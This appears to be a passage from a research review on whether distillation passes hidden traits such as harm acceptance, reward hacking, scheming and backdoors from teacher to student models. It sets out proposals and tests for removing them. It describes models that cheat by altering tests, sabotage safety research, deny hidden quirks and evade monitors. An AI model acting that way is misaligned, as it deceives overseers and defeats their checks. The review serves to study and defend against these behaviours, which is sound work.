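The evidence that traits pass between unrelated models is strongest when the data is meaningful text. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 papers in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text. *Phantom Transfer*, by Andrew Draganov and colleagues, presents the effect as a form of data poisoning that can survive defenses applied to the data. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, by Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues, proposes a general mechanism based on what they call log-linearity. According to Blank and colleagues, the method in that paper selects a subset of a dataset so that training on the subset gives the student a bias that the full dataset didn't have. The bias can therefore come from the choice of examples, even if no single example is suspicious.

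Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested something closer to ordinary distillation. (Yu-Chien Tang is a different researcher from Angela Tang, who led the pretraining study.) They trained two teacher models from Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios but with opposite endings, making one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other less willing. On a test in which a model manages some operation and must choose between its objective and people's safety, the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 24.9 percent of scenarios, the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3 percent, and the original model in 50.6 percent.

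The teachers then answered science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and trained each student on one correct answer per question from its teacher. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. The students got better at this kind of question, as intended, but also took on their teacher's attitude to harm. The students included Qwen2.5-7B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B.

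| Student | Harm avoided, harm-avoiding teacher | Harm avoided, harm-accepting teacher | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |

The teachers differed by 31.4 points, so most of the difference reached students with different pretrained weights, in one case from a different company. Passing numbers between different models typically transfers only one to three points. With teachers based on a Mistral model, the effect was weaker, and the Granite students barely differed. The teacher also had no consistent effect in tests of whether students refuse harmful requests, so the students had learned a fairly specific way of making decisions.

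As with number lists, the divergence tokens carried part of the signal. They made up about 2 percent of each answer here and were often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving them out of the loss reduced the difference to 9.5 points between the Granite students and 19.6 between the Qwen students. Leaving out the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, didn't have this effect. The remaining differences were statistically significant, so leaving out the divergence tokens isn't a complete defense.

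The attitude also passed through the teacher's scores alone. In an on-policy version, the students wrote their own answers to 6,943 questions and the teacher scored only the tokens they had written. Its scores therefore gave no probabilities for other words, unlike the labels that revealed the preference for bears. Granite students avoided harm in 42.5 percent of scenarios when scored by the harm-avoiding teacher and 33.4 percent when scored by the harm-accepting one. For Qwen students, the figures were 35.8 and 28.4 percent.

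A signal can be hidden from people without being specific to one model. The signal in the owl numbers seems to depend on a particular set of weights, since an unrelated model didn't pick it up. Tang and Yen's answers also looked innocent, but models with quite different weights learned the attitude from them. They learned it even after another model rewrote the answers, which should have disrupted any code that depended on exact wording. The answers probably contained subtle regularities in how the teachers reasoned or expressed themselves, which any capable model could learn from enough examples.

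New weights offer some protection against a signal of the first kind and very little against the second. A randomly initialized student that learned to reason from a harm-accepting teacher's answers would have to learn whatever attitude those answers convey, or at least would have no earlier training to counteract it. Tang and Yen tried to correct their students afterwards, with only partial success. Finetuning on safe examples made students avoid harm less often. Training them to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones made them avoid harm more often, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less often than students of the original model given the same training.

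## Distilling a model suspected of hidden misalignment

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the unwanted behavior, so they knew what to look for in the student. Developers who suspect a powerful model of pursuing hidden goals don't know what the behavior is or what triggers it. The model might also shape its outputs to influence the student if it detected that it was writing training data.

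### Choosing what the teacher demonstrates

Redwood Research's proposal, written by Ryan Greenblatt, relies on developers' control over distillation data. When developers first train a powerful model, they have to use whatever text and reinforcement learning tasks make it most capable. Once they have the model, they can easily use it to generate examples on any inputs. They can pick inputs that bring out the skills they need and discard any outputs that look bad.

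His example involves reward hacking, or earning a high reward without doing the task, for instance by altering the tests that check a program. Suppose a model gained its capabilities only by training on tasks where it often cheated, and this led it to scheme, meaning that it pursues its own goals and hides them. Developers might find it easy to finetune the model to stop cheating on one set of tasks, even if it kept scheming. They could then collect its work on those tasks, discard any remaining cheating and train a student on the rest. If rewards for cheating caused the scheming, the student might not end up scheming, because nobody rewarded it for cheating.

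This resembles Unlearn-and-Distill, with cheating in place of Korean. But the developers suppress only the cheating, and hope that the scheming disappears with it.

Greenblatt gives two reasons why developers might be unable to filter out cheating during the original training. An attempt that is partly a cheat can still teach the model something useful, and reinforcement learning favors any cheating that gets past the filter. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), when researchers penalized or filtered out the cheating that a monitor detected, models kept cheating, almost entirely in ways the monitor couldn't detect. Distillation doesn't train the teacher to get past the filter, though a scheming teacher might try to anyway.

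### Bad examples that the filter misses

The proposal could fail because some harmful examples are too subtle to filter out. If the student needs to be good at safety research, for example, its data may have to include the teacher's safety research, which the teacher could sabotage in ways that reviewers don't notice.

A few examples of cheating in the distillation data can lead a student to cheat later. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and a test file they could edit. The researchers collected 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the tests, about 1.2 percent of them by cheating. Students trained on these solutions almost never cheated at first, but one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, came to cheat on 96 percent of puzzles during later reinforcement learning. Without distillation, the same model didn't learn to cheat during reinforcement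 learning. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated either way, so the effect depends on the student.

Removing only some of the bad examples from the training data may not help. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), researchers finetuned a Qwen model on 605 examples of reward hacking mixed with harmless ones, which raised its score on a 100-point hacking scale from 20.9 to 63.5. Deleting 151 of the 605 examples changed the score by 0.2 points.

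If the student misbehaves because the filter misses bad examples, it should behave better as the filter catches more of them. Developers can estimate how many the filter misses by planting bad examples of their own, but a more capable teacher might write subtler ones. If the student still misbehaves after researchers have removed every bad example from a controlled dataset, something else must be responsible.

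Greenblatt also suggests questioning the student during training. At first the student isn't scheming, but it is too weak to recognize the sabotage. By the end it may understand the sabotage well enough to imitate it, and may lie about it. In between, there may be a period when it understands the sabotage and would still report it. Developers could try to lengthen this period by leaving the most suspicious examples until last, and could ask questions in a format very unlike the training data. This only works if the bad examples are the sole source of the scheming.

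### Harmless examples that still reveal the teacher

Even if the training data contains no bad actions, it may contain enough information about the teacher for the student to develop much the same internal structure. Greenblatt considers this plausible, and the experiments on subliminal learning support his view.

The closest test is in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, by his colleagues Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026). Their 14 teachers came from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden quirks. Other researchers had made each teacher by finetuning Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to have a quirk and then to deny it. One subtly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The students started from the original Llama model and were trained on the teachers' answers to everyday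 instructions.

When pressed to reveal a hidden goal, the teachers described their quirks in 22 percent of answers on average, while the students did so in 65 percent at their most revealing checkpoints. In a version with sampled text, removing every example that visibly showed the quirk made no significant difference. One teacher's quirk was to become much peppier as a conversation went on. Single answers can't show this, yet its students described the quirk in over 80 percent of answers.

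These results measure what the students said about themselves, so they show that information about the hidden behavior passed through ordinary outputs. They don't establish that the students would behave the same way under the right conditions.

A smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters described the quirks in only 18 percent of answers after training on the same data. This fits the earlier evidence that shared initialization matters, but the smaller model may have been less able to learn the quirks. A 70-billion-parameter model with the same pretraining as the teachers but different later training described the quirks in 63 percent of answers.

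Some harmless-looking data contains hints that any capable model could learn from. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to cheat on programming problems, kept 146 solutions that didn't cheat, and trained models on them without the prompt. GPT-4o cheated more after this training, even though a different model had written the solutions. Half of the written reasoning mentioned test cases, and about a third stated an intention to pass the tests, so a filter that checked only the final solutions would have missed these hints.

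Keyword filtering wasn't enough in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) either. Student models acquired a teacher's preference for an unsafe action from records of safe tasks that didn't call for that action.

A direct test would be to train two students of the same size and architecture on the same filtered data, one starting from the teacher's earlier checkpoint and the other from random weights. If both acquired the hidden behavior, the data would contain enough information to pass it on without a shared initialization. If only the first did, the shared initialization would be the more likely explanation. If neither did, that would be evidence that distillation on filtered data does not pass on hidden behavior, at least of that kind.

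### Misalignment that training would produce anyway

Perhaps training a capable model to perform well tends to produce a schemer whatever data is used, because schemers are among the easiest solutions for training to find. A new student would then become a schemer too, even if it started from random weights and trained only on clean examples. Greenblatt says this case might be "basically hopeless".

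If students of teachers known to be safe started scheming, that would be evidence that training by itself favors scheming, and if they stayed safe at the same level of capability, that would be evidence against it. Prasanna and colleagues ran a control with a harmless teacher, and for 12 of the 14 quirks they tested, its student claimed to have the quirk in at most 1.5 percent of answers. But nobody expects training by itself to favor a quirk like loyalty to Russia, so this result is only weak evidence about scheming.

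The reinforcement learning experiment by Khalifa and colleagues is more relevant to the worry about scheming, because two of its eight models learned to cheat without seeing any examples of cheating. However, the reward directly encouraged cheating, while distillation rewards only matching the teacher's outputs. Replacing reinforcement learning with distillation might therefore remove one cause of scheming, but it would not affect any tendency to scheme that comes with capability.

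### A student that predicts many agents

Greenblatt also hopes, more speculatively, that a student that does learn some of the teacher's scheming might behave less consistently than the teacher. Reinforcement learning may have made the teacher a single coherent agent with the same plan in every conversation. The student has only learned to predict the teacher's text, which many different agents could have written, so it might behave like one of these agents on one occasion and a different one on the next.

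Even if all of these agents were schemers, they wouldn't share a plan, and some of their plans would be bad. Suppose that each time there is an opportunity for sabotage, the student behaves like an agent drawn at random, and 5 percent of the agents would try something clumsy enough to notice. Over 100 opportunities, the chance of at least one clumsy attempt would be

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

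A single coherent schemer could avoid every clumsy attempt. It might also control how its own network responds to further training, which an agent that the student merely predicts could not necessarily do.

Greenblatt objects that the teacher's outputs may identify the teacher too precisely. Reinforcement learning often narrows a model's outputs to a few favored patterns. A student that matches those patterns exactly may also predict exactly what this teacher would do in rare situations, including its plan for them. This is more believable because the GPT-2 students reproduced arbitrary labels for sequences missing from their data. Researchers could test the objection by distilling a teacher with a planted behavior into many students with different random seeds. If all the students responded to the trigger the same way, the hope that distillation removes hidden behavior would look much weaker.

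If the student is only predicting a schemer, developers may be able to change what it predicts. Greenblatt suggests training it to imitate people or a weaker, trustworthy model, then using a little reinforcement learning to recover lost skill. During distillation, developers could label the powerful model's text "Potentially misaligned AI" and the trustworthy text "Fully aligned AI", then use only the second label afterwards.

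Some evidence suggests that the first step can work for misalignment that isn't hidden. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers started students from openly misaligned models and trained them on outputs from the aligned original. The students became almost as well aligned as the original, though the researchers think the original's earlier safety training may have helped. The second step looks riskier because Khalifa and colleagues' students also behaved well until reinforcement learning brought out what they had learned from a few bad examples.

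### Choosing the student and the data

The original base model is usually the student that takes the least compute to train, so developers can repeat the distillation many times, for example leaving out a different part of the data each time to find which examples cause a behavior. But it shares its starting weights with the teacher, and most of the strongest transfer results come from such pairs. It must also already be free of coherent misalignment, which Greenblatt thought was a good assumption for base models not much more powerful than those of 2025.

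A student with random weights avoids both problems but takes much more compute to train. Greenblatt thinks this could still take substantially less compute than ordinary pretraining when developers need only some of the teacher's skills. The student could need more compute if future models did much of their reasoning in internal states instead of text, because it would have to learn that reasoning from outputs alone. UNDO, which starts from a damaged copy of the teacher, takes less compute, but nobody seems to have tested it on an unknown trigger.

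In early tests by Prasanna and colleagues, soft labels transferred more of the teacher's quirks than sampled text did. The researchers wanted to expose the quirks, so they trained their main students on soft labels, using the teacher's 20 most probable tokens at each position. Developers who want a student without the quirks have reason to prefer sampled text, though they would need more of it.

Choosing how broad a range of data to use involves a similar trade-off. Prasanna and colleagues also tried to transfer a teacher's mathematical skill without its preference for an animal. The teacher was a Qwen model whose system prompt gave it a favorite animal, and the student was the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The training data mixed everyday instructions with difficult math problems, and the researchers removed every answer that hinted at the animal. The student still acquired the preference,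 which is another case of transfer between different models. The researchers then tried several changes to the data.

| Training data | Student names the animal | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 examples, used once | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 examples, used 16 times | 2% | about the same |
| Questions reworded | 22% | 78% |
| Answers reworded in sections | 11% | 73% |
| Whole answers reworded | 5% | 53% |

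Repeating a smaller set of examples more times worked remarkably well here, probably because the student memorized specific wording instead of learning the teacher's general tendencies. But a thousand examples can't demonstrate everything a general-purpose model needs to do. Greenblatt expects that keeping a powerful model's full abilities might take a huge number of examples, and in earlier experiments, preferences transferred more strongly as the number of different examples grew. So developers who want a full replacement for the teacher may have to train on many different examples, which would also transfer more of the teacher's traits.

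Another method worked about as well. During training, the researchers gave the student a system prompt asking for the animal preference, so that the student would associate the preference with the prompt, and they removed the prompt afterwards. This helped only when the prompt was specific enough about the animal, and developers can't write such a prompt for a goal they haven't identified.

### What else the student loses

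A benchmark score may not show which useful abilities a student has lost. Wang cites a study of distilled code models in which accuracy tests missed differences in up to 62 percent of behavior, and students' performance dropped up to 285 percent more than their teachers' under adversarial attacks.

Distilled models can do worse on some measures and better on others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared students of reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models. The students gave stereotyped answers to 10.5 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9 percent for the ordinary models. In one privacy test, however, the students leaked information 49.7 percent of the time, compared with 96.5 percent for the ordinary models.

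Wang proposes that each distillation paper include a short statement of the student's intended use, the abilities it needs for that use, any losses in those abilities, and why the remaining losses are acceptable. Wang also points out that a difference from the teacher can be an improvement. For a suspect teacher, the most important improvement would be the loss of the hidden behavior, but developers can't list it without knowing what that behavior is. If they instead tried to make the student match the teacher on as many rare inputs as possible, they might copy the hidden behavior along with the rare skills.

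### Finding an unknown trait in the weights

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2026) describes STIFLE, a method researchers can use to search for a transferred trait without knowing what it is. They have one teacher write datasets for several unrelated tasks, then finetune a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset. If the trait affects everything the teacher writes, it should change the weights in much the same way each time, whereas the changes that carry skills should vary by task.

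Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in the weights after training on dataset $j$, and $\bar{\Delta}$ the average change over $m$ datasets. The method estimates the direction of the trait as

$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta} \rVert}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\Delta_j - \bar{\Delta})(\Delta_j - \bar{\Delta})^\top$$

where $S$ measures how the changes vary between datasets, and the inverse applies only within the directions that the datasets share. If the trait and a skill vary independently, this calculation divides the average size of each by its variance. For example, suppose the trait has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01, while the skill has an average of 5 and a variance of 5. The average change points mostly toward the skill. After the division, the trait has a weight of 100 and the skill a weight of 1, so the estimate points almost entirely toward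 the trait.

Egan and colleagues tested this on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with ten tasks that included number lists, code and news summaries. They calculated the direction from nine tasks and subtracted it from the model trained on the tenth. At the right strength, this removed the preference with almost no effect on the task. When they moved the weights much further along the same direction, the model began to mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. A developer could notice this without already suspecting an animal preference.

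They haven't tested conditional traits such as backdoors. They argue that a trait that transfers inconsistently is mostly harmless because the student won't acquire it reliably. This argument gives little reassurance about a behavior that appears only under rare conditions.

A hidden conditional behavior could still change the weights consistently, in which case STIFLE might find its direction, but recognizing it would be harder. In the two-weight illustration, the weight $b$ matters only when the trigger is present. If faint traces in the data had given $b$ to every student, developers could exaggerate it by any amount and see no effect on inputs without the trigger. They could remove the direction without understanding it, but the method always returns some direction, and the one they remove might encode a skill that every task uses.

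### Checking success without the trigger

Ordinary testing reveals little about a sufficiently rare behavior. If $n$ independent tests show no sign of it, developers can be 95 percent confident only that it appears on less than about $3/n$ of such inputs. If a trigger occurs once in 100 million inputs, they would need about 300 million tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior at least once, and they would also have to recognize it. Attack success rates and relearning tests don't help here, because developers don't know which trigger or capability to test.

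Prasanna and colleagues suggest testing the student for evidence of whether the teacher is misaligned. A capable, misaligned teacher might recognize a test and behave well, so passing is weak evidence that it is aligned. If its misalignment transfers to a weaker student, the student may be worse at hiding it. If it doesn't transfer, developers may get a useful and safe model. The plan fails if the student becomes misaligned and hides it well enough to avoid detection.

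In the AuditBench experiments, another language model read three answers from a model and tried to identify that model's quirk without any hints. It identified at least the quirk's topic 78 percent of the time for students and 38 percent for teachers. For some quirks, students confessed more often early in training than later, perhaps because they learned the quirk before they learned to hide it. Developers should therefore question the student at every saved checkpoint. But the final student in Greenblatt's proposal is meant to be about as capable as its teacher, so a clean result from that student may be no more informative than one from the teacher.

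A student can also have a hidden behavior that it can't describe. With a second set of teachers, trained by a different method to deny their quirks, students confessed in only 7 percent of answers. Prasanna and colleagues think these teachers had probably lost much of their ability to describe their quirks, although better concealment could also explain the result. They suspect that backdoored models can't describe their backdoors either. If so, a student could honestly deny having a backdoor and still respond to its trigger. The approach is meant for models that evade audits through strategic reasoning, but nobody has tried it on one. The teachers had only been trained to deny their quirks, and no existing test model reliably evades audits through such reasoning.

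Developers could also plant several backdoors in a copy of the suspect teacher, distill that copy using the same process, and test whether the student responds to the planted triggers. If any of the backdoors survived, developers would have good reason to distrust the process. If none did, a backdoor already in the teacher might still survive, because its trigger could differ from the ones they chose to test. In earlier experiments, backdoors were much more likely to survive when their triggers shared parts with ordinary data, and developers don't know whether the real trigger does.
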